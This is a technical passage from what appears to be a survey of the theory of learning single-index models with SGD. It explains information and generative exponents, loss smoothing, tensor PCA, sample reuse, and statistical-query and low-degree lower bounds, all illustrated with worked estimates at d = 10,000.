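The last step of the argument is a heuristic, as Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi themselves point out, because sampling errors are random rather than adversarial. SGD also updates on one example at a time instead of first estimating averages, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* notes that it fits the CSQ framework only heuristically. Two steps on the same example amount to a non-correlational query, and some methods of this kind need far fewer than d^(k/2) samples.

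The logarithm also matters at moderate d. With a million queries and d = 10,000, log(qd) is 23. If the unspecified constant is 1, this lowers the bound for the cubic from a million samples to about 9,000. The exponent k/2 describes how the requirement grows with d.

### Averaging the loss over a ring

Damian and colleagues change only the loss. Take the current weight vector w, move a distance λ in a random direction v perpendicular to w, and rescale the result to length 1:

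(w + λv)/√(1 + λ²).

The smoothed loss of an example at w is the average of its ordinary loss over all points on the sphere at a fixed angle from w. The parameter λ sets this angle, which is 45 degrees for λ = 1 and about 84 degrees for λ = 10. The algorithm runs spherical SGD on the smoothed loss, with one fresh example per step.

For Hermite polynomials the average has an exact formula, so nobody needs to sample points on the ring. For the neuron He_3(w·x), smoothing gives

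(1 + λ²)^(−3/2)·[He_3(w·x) + 3λ²·(w·x)·R],

where R is the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to w, divided by its average d − 1, minus 1. R is positive when an input is longer than average and negative when it is shorter. Its typical size is √(2/d), or 0.014 for d = 10,000.

The new term helps because the target's average slope depends on the length of the input. Among inputs whose squared length is 1% above average, z = u·x has variance about 1.01, so the average slope of z³ − 3z is about 3·1.01 − 3 = 0.03. Among inputs whose squared length is 1% below average, it is about −0.03. These slopes cancel over the whole distribution, which is why the cubic's first Hermite coefficient is zero. Multiplying by R prevents the cancellation, so the average of y·R·x points along u with length about 6/d, whatever the value of w.

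Ordinary neurons cannot use this information because their output and gradient coefficient depend on x only through w·x. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound assumes a predictor of the form h(Wx), so it doesn't apply to the smoothed loss.

### The best smoothing radius is d^(1/4)

Leaving out constants and the common factor λ^(−3), smoothing changes the signal for the cubic from α² to

α² + λ²/d.

At a random start with d = 10,000, α² is 0.0001. With λ = 10, the new term is 0.01, a hundred times larger. The common factor shrinks signal and noise equally, so a larger learning rate makes up for it.

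The new term also adds noise. In the gradient, the original neuron multiplies x by (w·x)² − 1, which has typical size √2. The new term multiplies x by λ²R, which has typical size λ²·√(2/d). The two are equal when λ² = √d, so λ = d^(1/4), or 10 in the example. Below this radius, the added noise is smaller than the existing noise, so increasing λ strengthens the signal with little extra noise. Above it, signal and noise both grow like λ², so their ratio near the equator stops improving. A larger radius also slows progress later in the run, because the added noise overwhelms the original α² signal when that signal should take over.

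For general k, the drift after smoothing depends on whether k is odd or even. Smoothing replaces α^k in the population loss by the average of (α + λ·(v·u))^k, up to a factor. Since v·u is symmetric about zero, with typical size 1/√d, its odd powers average to zero. For odd k, the term with the lowest power of α is α·(λ²/d)^((k−1)/2), which is linear in α, so the drift near the equator is constant. For even k, the lowest power that affects the gradient is α², so the drift there is proportional to α.

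Damian and colleagues measure progress by the squared signal divided by the squared length of the gradient, the same ratio that gave d^(k−1) for the cubic without smoothing. For λ up to d^(1/4) it becomes:

| Alignment α | Odd k | Even k |
|---|---|---|
| below λ/√d | (λ²/d)^(k−1)/d | α²·(λ²/d)^(k−2)/d |
| above λ/√d | α^(2k−2)/d | α^(2k−2)/d |

The bottom row is the ratio without smoothing. Smoothing therefore helps only until the alignment reaches λ/√d, which is d^(−1/4) at the largest useful radius, or 0.1 for d = 10,000. Near the equator, a smoothed loss with odd k behaves like a link function with k = 1, but with a very weak signal. With even k it behaves like z², and the alignment grows exponentially.

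The drift for odd k is nonzero at the equator, so it would also push a run that starts with negative alignment across to the positive side. On the unsmoothed cubic, only noise can do this. The theorem still assumes a positive start.

### Adding up the steps

With the best learning rate at each moment, α grows per step by the ratio in the table divided by 2α. For the cubic with λ = 10 and d = 10,000, the ratio starts at 10⁻⁸, so α² grows by about 10⁻⁸ per step and reaches 0.01 after a million steps. Without smoothing, the climb from α = 0.1 also takes about a million samples. The two halves of the run have the same order for every odd k, and for even k the first half is longer by a logarithm. Both give

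d^(k−1)/λ^(2k−4) steps.

With a constant smoothing radius λ, the number of samples needed scales as d^(k−1), the same as for ordinary one-pass SGD. For the cubic (k = 3), it scales as d²/λ², so doubling λ cuts the samples to a quarter. The largest radius, λ = d^(1/4), brings the number down to d^(3/2) for the cubic and d^(k/2) for general k.

In the full theorem, λ and the learning rate stay fixed until the alignment is close to 1. For the cubic at λ = 10, the learning rate is about 0.01, ignoring logarithms. Smoothing makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller, so each step moves w by about 0.001, ten times as far as a step on the unsmoothed loss. Once the alignment is close to 1, the algorithm sets λ to zero, lets the learning rate decay, and needs about d/ε more samples to bring the loss down to ε. The total is d^(k/2) + d/ε samples, up to logarithms. *Computational-Statistical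 Gaps*, the 2024 paper on the data requirements of single-index models, cites training wide three-layer networks as another way to match the CSQ bound in polynomial time.

### Experiments and a weakness

Damian and colleagues tested the exponent on normalized Hermite polynomials of degree k = 3, 4 and 5, in dimensions from 256 to 8,192. They set λ = d^(1/4) and used batches of up to 8,192 examples. They started each run at an alignment of α = 1/√d and counted the samples it took to reach α² = 0.5, with ten random seeds per setting. For each degree, they fitted a power of d to the counts. The fitted exponents were close to k/2, or 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

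The largest d is 32 times the smallest. For the cubic, an exponent of 1.5 means about 180 times as many samples over this range, and an exponent of 2 would mean about 1,000 times as many, so the fit is enough to distinguish the two exponents. In every run the neuron had the same Hermite polynomial as the target.

The proof allows random label noise that averages to zero. Smoothing is much less robust when the labels deviate systematically from every function of a single direction. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) shows that at the start, with λ = d^(1/4), such deviations can overwhelm the signal unless the best possible squared error is below about d^(−k/4), which is 0.001 for the cubic with d = 10,000. The paper calls this condition too strict to hold in reality.

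### Tensor PCA and the partial trace

Damian and colleagues took the idea of smoothing from *tensor PCA*, the problem of finding a planted direction in a noisy array. The array has k indices, each running from 1 to d. For k = 3, its entry at position (i, j, l) is

u_i·u_j·u_l + noise of size 1/√n.

Here n sets the noise level and corresponds to the number of samples. For d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, the array has a trillion entries, and a typical entry has a signal of 10⁻⁶ and noise of 10⁻³.

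The thresholds match those of single-index models. About d samples contain enough information to find u, gradient descent from a random start needs about d^(k−1), and the best known polynomial-time algorithms need about d^(k/2). The two problems share these thresholds because, when the target and the neuron are both He_k, minimizing the correlation loss over n examples is the same as maximizing the product of an array with k copies of w. For the cubic, the array's entries with distinct i, j and l are averages of y·x_i·x_j·x_l, up to scaling. On average they equal the entries of the planted array, and their errors have size 1/√n. The correspondence is not exact, because these errors, unlike those in tensor PCA, are not independent Gaussians.

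The *partial trace*, an estimator by Hopkins and colleagues, reduces the array by summing over pairs of equal indices. For k = 3, it produces a vector whose i-th coordinate is the sum of the entries at (i, j, j) over all j. The squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, so the signal in the i-th coordinate is u_i. The noise in each coordinate is a sum of d independent terms and has size √(d/n). At n = d^(3/2), the noise vector is d^(1/4) times as long as the signal, so the estimate has an alignment with u of about d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for d = 10,000. Smoothing stops helping at the same alignment, d^(−1/4).

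For k = 4, the sum leaves a matrix whose leading eigenvector estimates u once n exceeds about d². In general, the partial trace alone needs about d^(k/2) samples for even k and d^((k+1)/2) for odd k. Running gradient descent from this estimate lowers the requirement for odd k to d^(k/2).

Applied to the cubic single-index model, the partial trace is the average over the data of

y·(‖x‖² − d − 2)·x.

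This estimator weights each example by how much longer than usual its input is, as the new term in the smoothed loss does. As λ goes to infinity, gradient descent on the smoothed loss of a fixed data set converges to this estimator. Anandkumar and colleagues had already proved that smoothing reaches the d^(k/2) rate in tensor PCA for k = 3, and Biroli and colleagues gave heuristic arguments for larger k.

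### Can the noise of SGD do the smoothing?

In practice nobody averages the loss over a ring, but minibatch SGD might have a similar effect. Its noise scatters the weights around a reference point while the curvature of the loss pulls them back, so over short periods they fill a small cloud. The width of the cloud depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Over longer periods the weights follow the gradient averaged over the cloud, which is a smoothed gradient. Damian and colleagues therefore conjecture that, with the right learning rate and batch size, minibatch SGD needs only d^(k/2) samples even without explicit smoothing.

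No published proof or experiment appears to settle whether the noise of ordinary SGD provides the benefit of smoothing, but the closest results mostly suggest that it does not. Barzilai and Shamir's d^(k−1) lower bound shows that it does not in the setting the bound covers. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that larger batches of fresh examples do not save samples either. *From Information to Generative Exponent* describes a 2025 algorithm that does reach the optimal rate, but it perturbs the weights and averages explicitly.

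Those results are for fresh examples, but the conjecture concerns the loss on a fixed data set. Tensor PCA is closer to that setting because its noisy array stays the same throughout. Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every moment. Their algorithm first runs the dynamics with so much noise that the positions visited are spread almost uniformly over the sphere. It then starts a second run with much less noise, from the average of those positions if k is odd and from the leading eigenvector of their second-moment matrix if k is even. Das and Schramm prove that, from a random start, this algorithm finds u at the noise level that corresponds to d^(k/2) samples.

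Averaging the position over the path works like the partial trace. At any one time the position is essentially uncorrelated with u, but the planted direction biases every coordinate very slightly, and averaging over a long run makes this bias detectable. For odd k at the threshold, the averaged position has an alignment of about d^(−1/4) with u, the same as the partial trace. The proof requires a first run of length about d^(2k−2), or 10¹⁶ for the cubic at d = 10,000. Das and Schramm think the corresponding run length for their discrete version of the algorithm, where u has coordinates ±1, is an artifact of the analysis.

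They also believe that the averaging is necessary whenever n is far below d^(k−1), and that changing the noise level during the run would not be enough. With a lot of noise, no single position carries the signal, and with little noise, the dynamics is conjectured to stay trapped near the equator. A proof is out of reach of current methods. Even if they are right about tensor PCA, minibatch SGD could behave differently, because its noise depends on the data and the current weights, while Langevin noise is equally strong in every direction.

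Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured that SGD on a fixed data set succeeds with d^(k/2) samples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) describes this as a conjecture about the optimal rate. For the cubic, the optimal rate turned out to be much lower, because SGD that uses each example twice needs only about d samples.

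## Using each sample twice: the cubic target in about d samples

For the cubic target y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, so averaging y·x over the data does not find u. The average of y³·z is

945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Cubing the labels before training therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, so one pass of SGD learns the target from about d samples instead of d².

If SGD takes two gradient steps on the same example, the second gradient contains higher powers of the label, even though the loss function is unchanged. The labels therefore don't need to be cubed explicitly.

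### Large labels give the direction away

The graph of z³ − 3z has a local maximum of 2 at z = −1 and a local minimum of −2 at z = 1. A label above 2 can therefore only come from z > 2, and a label below −2 only from z < −2. A label between −2 and 2 can come from three values of z, some positive and some negative.

In the average of y·z, the positive contribution from inputs with |z| above √3 exactly cancels the negative contribution from the others. Cubing y gives large labels more weight, so the average of y³·z is positive.

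A threshold works even better than cubing the labels. Let T(y) be 1 for labels above 2, −1 for labels below −2, and 0 otherwise. T(y) is nonzero for only 4.6% of examples, but the average of T(y)·z is 0.108, and averaging T(y)·x over 4d examples gives an alignment with u of about 0.7. For d = 10,000, that is 40,000 examples, compared with 100 million for one-pass SGD. Cubed labels need about 110d examples for the same alignment, because y³ has a typical size of 3,400 and a few huge values dominate the noise.

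### The generative exponent

The *generative exponent* g is the smallest information exponent that any relabelling T(y) with a finite average square can produce. Damian and colleagues introduced it in *Computational-Statistical Gaps*, with an equivalent definition that does not mention T: g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of He_k(z) over inputs with label y is non-zero for some range of labels. The cubic has g = 1 because labels near 3 occur only at z near 2.1, so the average of z over those inputs is non-zero.

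Leaving the labels unchanged is one choice of T, so g is never larger than k, and it can be much smaller. For example, if y = z·ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise independent of x, the average label is zero at every z, so every Hermite coefficient vanishes and k is infinite. But y² averages to z² at each z, so squaring the labels turns the problem into a noisy version of phase retrieval, with g = 2.

No polynomial f has a generative exponent g above 2. Let M be the largest value of |f(z)| for |z| ≤ 2. A label y with |y| > M can only come from |z| > 2, where z² − 1 is above 3. If T(y) is 1 for these labels and 0 for the rest, the average of T(y)·(z² − 1) is positive, so g is at most 2.

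If the polynomial f is not even, a threshold on one side brings g down to 1. We can assume that f grows without limit as z grows, flipping its sign if necessary. For a large enough c, labels above c come from z > a and, if the degree is even, also from z < −b. If T(y) is 1 for y > c and 0 otherwise, the average of T(y)·z is the Gaussian density at a, minus the density at b when the degree is even. This average can be zero for every large c only if a and b are always equal, which would make f even. For even f, relabelling cannot produce an exponent of 1, as the section on z² explained.

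Gradient steps do not easily produce the sharp edge of a threshold. Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu prove in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that raising the label to a power is enough. A high power of a polynomial concentrates the weight on its largest values, much as a threshold does. The power needed to reach an exponent of at most 2 has a bound that depends only on the polynomial's degree. The bound for reaching 1 also depends on how far the polynomial is from being even.

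### How two steps put the label inside the activation

Let σ be the neuron's activation and s = w·x its input on the current example. One step on the correlation loss with learning rate η gives the trial weights

w̃ = w + η·y·σ′(s)·x.

On the same example, the neuron's input is now

w̃·x = s + η·‖x‖²·y·σ′(s).

Since ‖x‖² is about d, the step that SGD takes from there is proportional to

y·σ′(s + ηd·y·σ′(s))·x.

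On a fresh example the factor in front of x would be y·σ′(s), which is linear in y. Here the label also sits inside σ′. Expanding σ′ around s turns the factor into

y·σ′(s) + ηd·y²·σ′(s)·σ″(s) + ½·(ηd)²·y³·σ′(s)²·σ‴(s) + …

The third term contains the cubed label. Near the equator s is almost independent of y, so the average of this term times x is

½·(ηd)²·324·(average of σ′(s)²·σ‴(s))·u.

For the activation He_3, the last average is 108. For some other activations it is zero, so the term gives no push along u at the equator. The theorems below therefore impose conditions on σ.

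These extra terms matter only if ηd is of order one, so the learning rate must be about 1/d, or 0.0001 for d = 10,000. Such a step moves w by only about 0.01, and its component along u is about a hundred times smaller. But the step lies along x, which has length 100, so the neuron's input on this example changes by about 1. On any other example it changes by about 0.01, because two random inputs are nearly perpendicular. The neuron's response to x now depends on x's label, even though the weights have gained almost no alignment with u.

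The same thing happens with ReLU, even though it has no useful second derivative. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Take s = 0.5 and ηd = 0.25. A label of −4 moves the neuron's input to −0.5, where the slope is zero, so the example contributes nothing to the second gradient. A label of −1 moves the input to 0.25, so the example still contributes. Examples with large negative labels drop out more often than those with small ones, so the average of y·x no longer cancels.

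For the cubic, the average gradient along u is now a constant instead of α². The learning rate can then be about 1/d, so the alignment rises by about 1/d per example and about d examples are enough. Each example requires two gradients, so the total falls from about d² gradients to about 2d.

### What has been proved

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, were the first to prove such a gain. They train only the first layer, taking two gradient steps on the same batch, whose size is a fixed multiple of d. If some polynomial of the labels has information exponent 1, the two steps are enough for weak recovery. For even targets, no fixed number of steps is enough.

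Their proof must handle weights that depend on all the examples at once, so it uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the interacting examples with a single random process. Each example's own label shifts the neuron's input on that example by an amount of order one, and the other examples together add noise of the same order. They call the shift "hidden progress" because it does not show up in the alignment.

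The simulations used one ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples. On He_3, reusing the batch produced clear alignment with the hidden direction at the second step, while steps on fresh batches of the same size produced none. On He_4, which is even, both methods failed. The theorem requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover these ReLU runs.

*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an algorithm that processes one example at a time. The algorithm computes the trial weights w̃ with a learning rate of order 1/d, evaluates the gradient there on the same example, and applies that gradient to the original weights w. The paper proves weak recovery within order d steps when a polynomial relabelling brings the exponent to 1, and within d·(log d)² steps when the lowest it can reach is 2. Every polynomial target falls into one of these two cases. The guarantee holds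 for half of the random starts of a single neuron, and adding a few neurons makes success likely.

This is close to methods that practitioners already use. With a positive trial rate, it is the extragradient method, a classical optimization algorithm. With a negative rate, the trial step goes uphill, as in sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss.

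Lee and colleagues find the direction and then fit the whole target, using a network whose number of neurons grows only like a power of log d. They train the first layer, drawing a new example every two steps, and then fit the output weights so the network also learns the unknown link function. For any polynomial link function, about d/ε² samples reduce the average squared error to ε when ε is not too small, up to logarithms and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree. For general link functions, they prove that about d^(g−1) samples suffice when g ≥ 2 and about d when g = 1, which is the rate of Ben Arous and colleagues with g in place of k.

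| Target | k | g | Samples, one pass | Samples, each used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | d·log d | d·log d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| He_4 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d·log d |
| He_5 | 5 | 1 | d⁴ | d |

The last column leaves out factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. At d = 10,000, the entries for He_5 are 10¹⁶ and 10,000.

These results refute the conjecture of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that d^(k/2) is the best possible rate for SGD on reused data. The two-step theorem of Dandi and colleagues refutes it for targets such as the cubic, and Lee and colleagues refute it for every polynomial with k above 2.

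In the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, each neuron gets its own polynomial activation with random coefficients. For the proof, the useful term in the expansion must have the right sign. Since the target is unknown, the only way to ensure this is to use enough neurons that the term has the right sign for some of them.

The other detail is that w loses some alignment at every step when it is rescaled to length 1. As η decreases, the signal from y³ shrinks like (ηd)³ but this loss shrinks only like (ηd)², so lowering η makes the loss larger relative to the signal. After each pair of steps, the algorithm therefore moves w most of the way back to where it was before the pair, keeping only a fraction r of the move. This multiplies the signal by r and the loss by r², so a small r makes the loss small relative to the signal.

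### An experiment with 1,024 ReLU neurons

Lee and colleagues also compared one-pass SGD with reusing data in a more ordinary setting. They trained a two-layer network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on labels He_3(u·x), with the squared loss and a step size of 1/d. One-pass SGD used fresh batches of 8 examples, while the other method took 16,384 gradient steps on a fixed set of n examples. They averaged ten runs for each combination of d and n.

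With reused data, the network reached a low test error once n was roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD did not achieve even weak recovery with d² samples or more. Its test error never fell, so the paper reports only its alignment.

The gap is large, but the experiment differs from the theorem. The theorem covers two visits per example, polynomial activations and layers trained one after the other, while the experiment trained all the weights together and used each example thousands of times. Both methods also used the same step size, whereas in the theory of one-pass SGD the step size should depend on k. A better-tuned one-pass run might have done better, although in theory it would still need about d² samples.

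### The learning rate decides which exponent applies

Using an example twice does not help if the trial step is too small. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu work out how the learning rate affects the algorithm that computes trial weights with rate η and then updates the original weights with a separate rate γ. They choose γ as large as the analysis allows.

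For the cubic, both y² and y³ matter. The average of y²·(z² − 1) is 36, so y² has information exponent 2. In the expansion, the y² term has the factor ηd and the y³ term has the factor (ηd)², which is smaller when ηd is below 1. The y³ term gives the first push away from the equator, and the y² term then makes the alignment grow exponentially.

The growth per step is about γ·ηd, and the rescaling limits γ to about ηd/d, which is η. Reaching a constant alignment therefore takes about

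d/(ηd)² = 1/(η²·d)

examples, up to logarithms. Ordinary one-pass learning through the term y·σ′(s) takes d², and the faster of the two mechanisms determines the total. They are equal at η = d^(−3/2). For d = 10,000, without constants and logarithms:

| Trial rate η | ηd | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10 thousand |

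Tsiolis and colleagues prove that these counts are necessary and sufficient for this algorithm, provided that the leading term in the expansion has the right sign. The switch occurs at a learning rate of d^(−3/2), which is also the rate that one-pass SGD has to use for the cubic, so repeating every example at the best one-pass rate would not help.

They tested the prediction with one He_3 neuron at d = 25, 50 and 75, starting every run at an alignment of 1/√d. As η increased, the number of samples needed stayed flat up to a critical value and then fell like a power of η. The critical value was lower for larger d. The flat stretch and the drop match the prediction, but a threefold range of d is too narrow to check the exponent −3/2.

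Tsiolis and colleagues also obtain a squared label without taking two steps on the same weights. Their *alternating SGD* first updates the output weight a of the neuron, which starts at 1, to

ã = 1 + η·y·σ(s),

and then uses ã in the gradient for the first layer on the same example. The gradient coefficient becomes y·σ′(s) + η·y²·σ(s)·σ′(s). The output weight goes back to 1 afterwards. For the cubic, the switch now occurs at η = d^(−1/2), which is 0.01 for d = 10,000, and a rate of order one brings the requirement down to about d samples. With more layers, updated in turn from the output backwards, higher powers of the label appear, though the proof for deeper networks requires a very sparse architecture and further conditions on the activation.

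The role of the learning rate raises the question of whether gradient flow on a fixed data set benefits from reuse, since it reuses every example continuously but in infinitely small steps. Tsiolis and colleagues find it puzzling that the best known guarantees for gradient flow under the squared loss still depend on k. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow to benefit from reuse as finite steps do. This is consistent with the known guarantees, which are only upper bounds. Many small steps on the same example can also add up to shift the neuron's input by an amount of order one, which two small steps cannot.

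### Why the correlational bound does not apply

The CSQ bound of about d^(k/2) samples applies only to gradients that are linear in the label. The gradient at w̃ is not, because w̃ already depends on the label of the example used to compute that gradient. The average of this gradient is a general statistical query, and the bounds for such queries depend on g. The lower bounds for one-pass SGD do not apply either, because they assume a fresh example at each step.

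Using an example a second time adds the non-linearity but no new information about u. Tsiolis and colleagues cite work by Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro in which one-pass SGD gains the same advantage from a different loss function. Using each example twice lets the user keep the usual loss without knowing which transformation the target requires, because a random choice of activations or trial rates supplies a suitable power of the label.

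### How far this is from ordinary training

Training usually goes through the whole data set several times, with many other examples between two uses of the same one. In the proofs for single examples, SGD uses each example twice in a row and then discards it. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the effect of reuse to survive in ordinary training, because different inputs are nearly perpendicular and so interfere very little with each other's contributions to w.

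By a rough estimate, this should hold when about d other examples come between the two visits to x. At η = 1/d, each of them shifts w·x by a random amount of about 1/√d, so together they shift it by about 1, the same size as the shift caused by x's own label. The label's effect is then still detectable on average, as in the two-step theorem of Dandi and colleagues, where the noise has the same relative size. With 100d examples between visits, the noise would be ten times the label's shift, and the second visit would help much less. But a target with g = 1 requires a far smaller data set than that.

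Real data sets also contain near-duplicates, so even a single pass over them reuses some information. Arnaboldi and colleagues mention the image collection CIFAR as an example. The proofs assume independent Gaussian inputs, which excludes such near-duplicates.

Other simplifications are harder to remove. The guarantees for single examples assume that the weights are rescaled to length 1 after each update, and those for the complete target assume that the layers are trained one after the other. Lee and colleagues leave open whether standard SGD, with many passes over the data and all weights trained together, needs equally few samples. Their experiment with 1,024 neurons suggests that it does for the cubic.

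## The target z² exp(−z²): what relabelling cannot make easier

Relabelling brings the exponent of every polynomial target down to 1 or 2, but it does nothing for

f(z) = z²·exp(−z²).

This function is zero at z = 0, rises to 1/e ≈ 0.37 at z = ±1 and then falls back towards zero. Both its information exponent k and its generative exponent g are 4, so using each example twice gives no improvement over one pass. Without constants and logarithms, the sample counts are:

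| Method | Samples | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 10 thousand |
| Best known efficient methods that tolerate label noise | d² | 100 million |
| One-pass SGD, or SGD that uses each sample twice | d³ | 1 trillion |

Exhaustive search takes exponential time, so the gap between the first two rows seems to come from requiring an efficient algorithm. The evidence that this gap is real comes from lower bounds for two restricted classes of algorithms.

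### Each label hides two values that balance

With s = z², the label is s·e^(−s), which rises until s = 1 and falls afterwards. Every label between 0 and 1/e can therefore come from either of two values of s, one below 1 and one above. For example, the label 0.303 comes from s = 0.5 or s = 1.756, which means z = ±0.71 or z = ±1.33.

The probability of each value, given the label, is proportional to the Gaussian density at z divided by the steepness of f there, because a steep stretch of the graph passes through any small range of labels quickly. The density is proportional to e^(−s/2) and the steepness is 2√s·e^(−s)·|1 − s|. Since √y = √s·e^(−s/2), the ratio is proportional to

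1/(√y·|1 − s|).

Multiplying by z² − 1 = s − 1 gives +1/√y for the larger value of s and −1/√y for the smaller one, so the two terms cancel exactly, whatever the label. In the example, the probabilities are 60.2% for s = 0.5 and 39.8% for s = 1.756, so the average of s is 1.

The average of T(y)·(z² − 1) is therefore zero for every function T of the label. Degrees 1 and 3 vanish as well, because z and −z are equally likely given y. Degree 4 survives. Since He_4(z) = (s − 1)² − 4(s − 1) − 2, its average given the label is

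(1 − s₁)·(s₂ − 1) − 2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the smaller and larger values of s. This is −1.62 in the example. It is negative for labels above about 0.12 and positive below. The plain labels also correlate with He_4, with c_4 = −4√3/27 ≈ −0.26, which is why k is 4 too.

The cancellation depends on the exact form of f. Replacing exp(−z²) with exp(−1.1z²) changes c_2 to −0.011 and lowers both exponents to 2, although a signal this weak helps only when d is very large. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues call functions with g above 2 fine-tuned and unstable, apart from parity-like problems (*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, 2026).

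Still, in the paper that introduced the generative exponent, Damian and colleagues construct a smooth, bounded f with g = k for every k. They start from a set of points z that share one label and have the right moments. As the label changes, they move the points continuously by solving a differential equation that keeps all the lower moments matched. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the labels leaves g unchanged.

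### The bound for statistical queries

General statistical queries can use the label in any way, so a bound for them covers every relabelling, unlike the correlational bound from the section on smoothing. Damian and colleagues consider an oracle that takes a function with values between 0 and 1 and returns its average p with an error of up to

√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n,

which is roughly the sampling error with n examples. They prove that an algorithm with d^r such queries cannot do noticeably better than a random guess unless n is at least a constant times

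d^(g/2)/r^g.

With polynomially many queries, r is a constant, and the bound for z²·exp(−z²) is d².

The proof compares the single-index model with a *null model*, in which inputs and labels have the same distributions as before but are independent of each other. Let m_j(y) be the average of He_j(z) given the label. An example (x, y) is more likely under hidden direction w than under the null model by the factor

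1 + Σ_j m_j(y)·He_j(w·x)/j!, with the sum starting at j = g.

The terms below degree g are missing because m_j is zero for every label. For two candidate directions with alignment ε, the average product of their two sums under the null model is

Σ_j A_j·ε^j, where A_j is the average of m_j(y)², divided by j!.

Near the equator, the first term, A_g·ε^g, dominates. The correlational bound comes from the same kind of sum, but its coefficients depend only on the average of y·He_j(z), so its first term has degree k.

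The rest is a counting argument like the one for parities. There are more than polynomially many directions whose pairwise alignments are all of order 1/√d, up to the factor r. If 1/n is well above A_g·ε^g, no single query can separate more than a small share of these directions from the null model, so the oracle can answer as if the labels were random and the algorithm learns almost nothing. For d = 10,000 and g = 4, ε is 0.01 and ε⁴ is 10⁻⁸, which puts the threshold for n at about 100 million.

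The count also requires the average square of each candidate's own sum to be finite. This holds with label noise but fails for noise-free labels, which narrow z down to four values. The theorem is stated without this condition, but the printed proof assumes the average is at most 1. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* with a proof that needs only matching moments. If the first m moments of z given the label agree with those of a Gaussian, a learner needs a tolerance τ of about d^(−m/4) or more than polynomially many queries. Here m = 3, so with the usual n = 1/τ² their theorem gives a lower bound of nearly d^(3/2) samples, which is weaker than d² but still far above d.

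### The bound for low-degree polynomials

The other framework, the *low-degree method*, uses all n examples at once to test whether the data come from the single-index model with a random u or from the null model. The tests are polynomials of degree at most D in the input coordinates, and they can depend on the labels in any way. Their *advantage* is the largest difference between a polynomial's averages under the two models, measured in units of its standard deviation under the null model. If the advantage is near zero, no such polynomial separates the two models by its average.

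The advantage has an explicit formula. Take two independent random directions with alignment ε. Choosing j of the n examples contributes about

(number of ways to choose j examples)·A_g^j·(average of ε^(gj)).

Since ε is about 1/√d, this is (A_g·n/d^(g/2))^j, up to a factor that depends only on j and g. For g = 4, the first term is 3·A_4·n/d². All the terms are small when n is well below d^(g/2). Damian and colleagues prove that, for D = (log d)², the advantage tends to zero whenever n is at most d^γ with γ < g/2.

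The j-dependent factor grows quickly, so polynomials of higher degree can succeed with less data. For g = 4, the advantage of polynomials of degree D stays bounded up to about d²/D samples. Evaluating such a polynomial takes up to about d^D operations, so halving the data doubles the exponent of the running time. Tensor PCA has the same trade-off.

This is a theorem about polynomials. Extending it to all efficient algorithms requires a conjecture that turned out to be false in its general form.

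### A spectral method that reaches d²

Damian and colleagues match the bound with an efficient algorithm. It relabels y as m_g(y) and then applies the partial trace from the section on smoothing. For g = 4 this means computing the average over the data of

m_4(y)·(‖x‖² − d − 4)·x·xᵀ,

minus a multiple of the identity matrix. The signal in this matrix is a multiple of u·uᵀ, so its leading eigenvector estimates u. About log d rounds of power iteration on the degree-4 array, each with fresh examples, then bring the estimate close to u. The algorithm never needs to store the matrix. It runs in about d³ operations, which is d per example.

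For even g above 2, the eigenvalues of the noise follow the same law as those of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which gives a precise threshold. When g = 4, the eigenvalue belonging to u separates from the noise once n exceeds d²/(12·A_4). For z²·exp(−z²), A_4 is about 0.23, so the threshold is about 0.36·d², or 36 million examples for d = 10,000. With the plain labels, minus their average, the threshold would be about 0.5·d², so relabelling lowers it by only about 30% for this target. Damian and colleagues proved the result for the eigenvalues and checked the eigenvector's alignment with u in simulations with d = 4,096.

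The method does not require knowing f. Under a mild condition, a random polynomial of the labels overlaps enough with m_g(y) for the method to work. When g is unknown, one can try several degrees and keep the direction that best fits held-out data.

### A two-layer network that reaches d²

Modified gradient training can reach the same rate. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer network to strong recovery with about d^(g/2) samples when g ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors. They describe their method as the first gradient-based training of such networks to match the statistical-query bound for every g.

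The algorithm takes about log d steps, each on a fresh batch of about d^(g/2) examples. At each step, it makes many perturbed copies of each neuron's weight vector w by adding a random unit vector to d^(−1/4)·w and rescaling the result to length 1. It averages the gradients over the copies, rescales the average to length 1, and takes a step more than twice as long as w. The copies lie about as far from w as the points on the smoothing method's ring at its best radius, but the algorithm samples them at random instead of using the exact formula.

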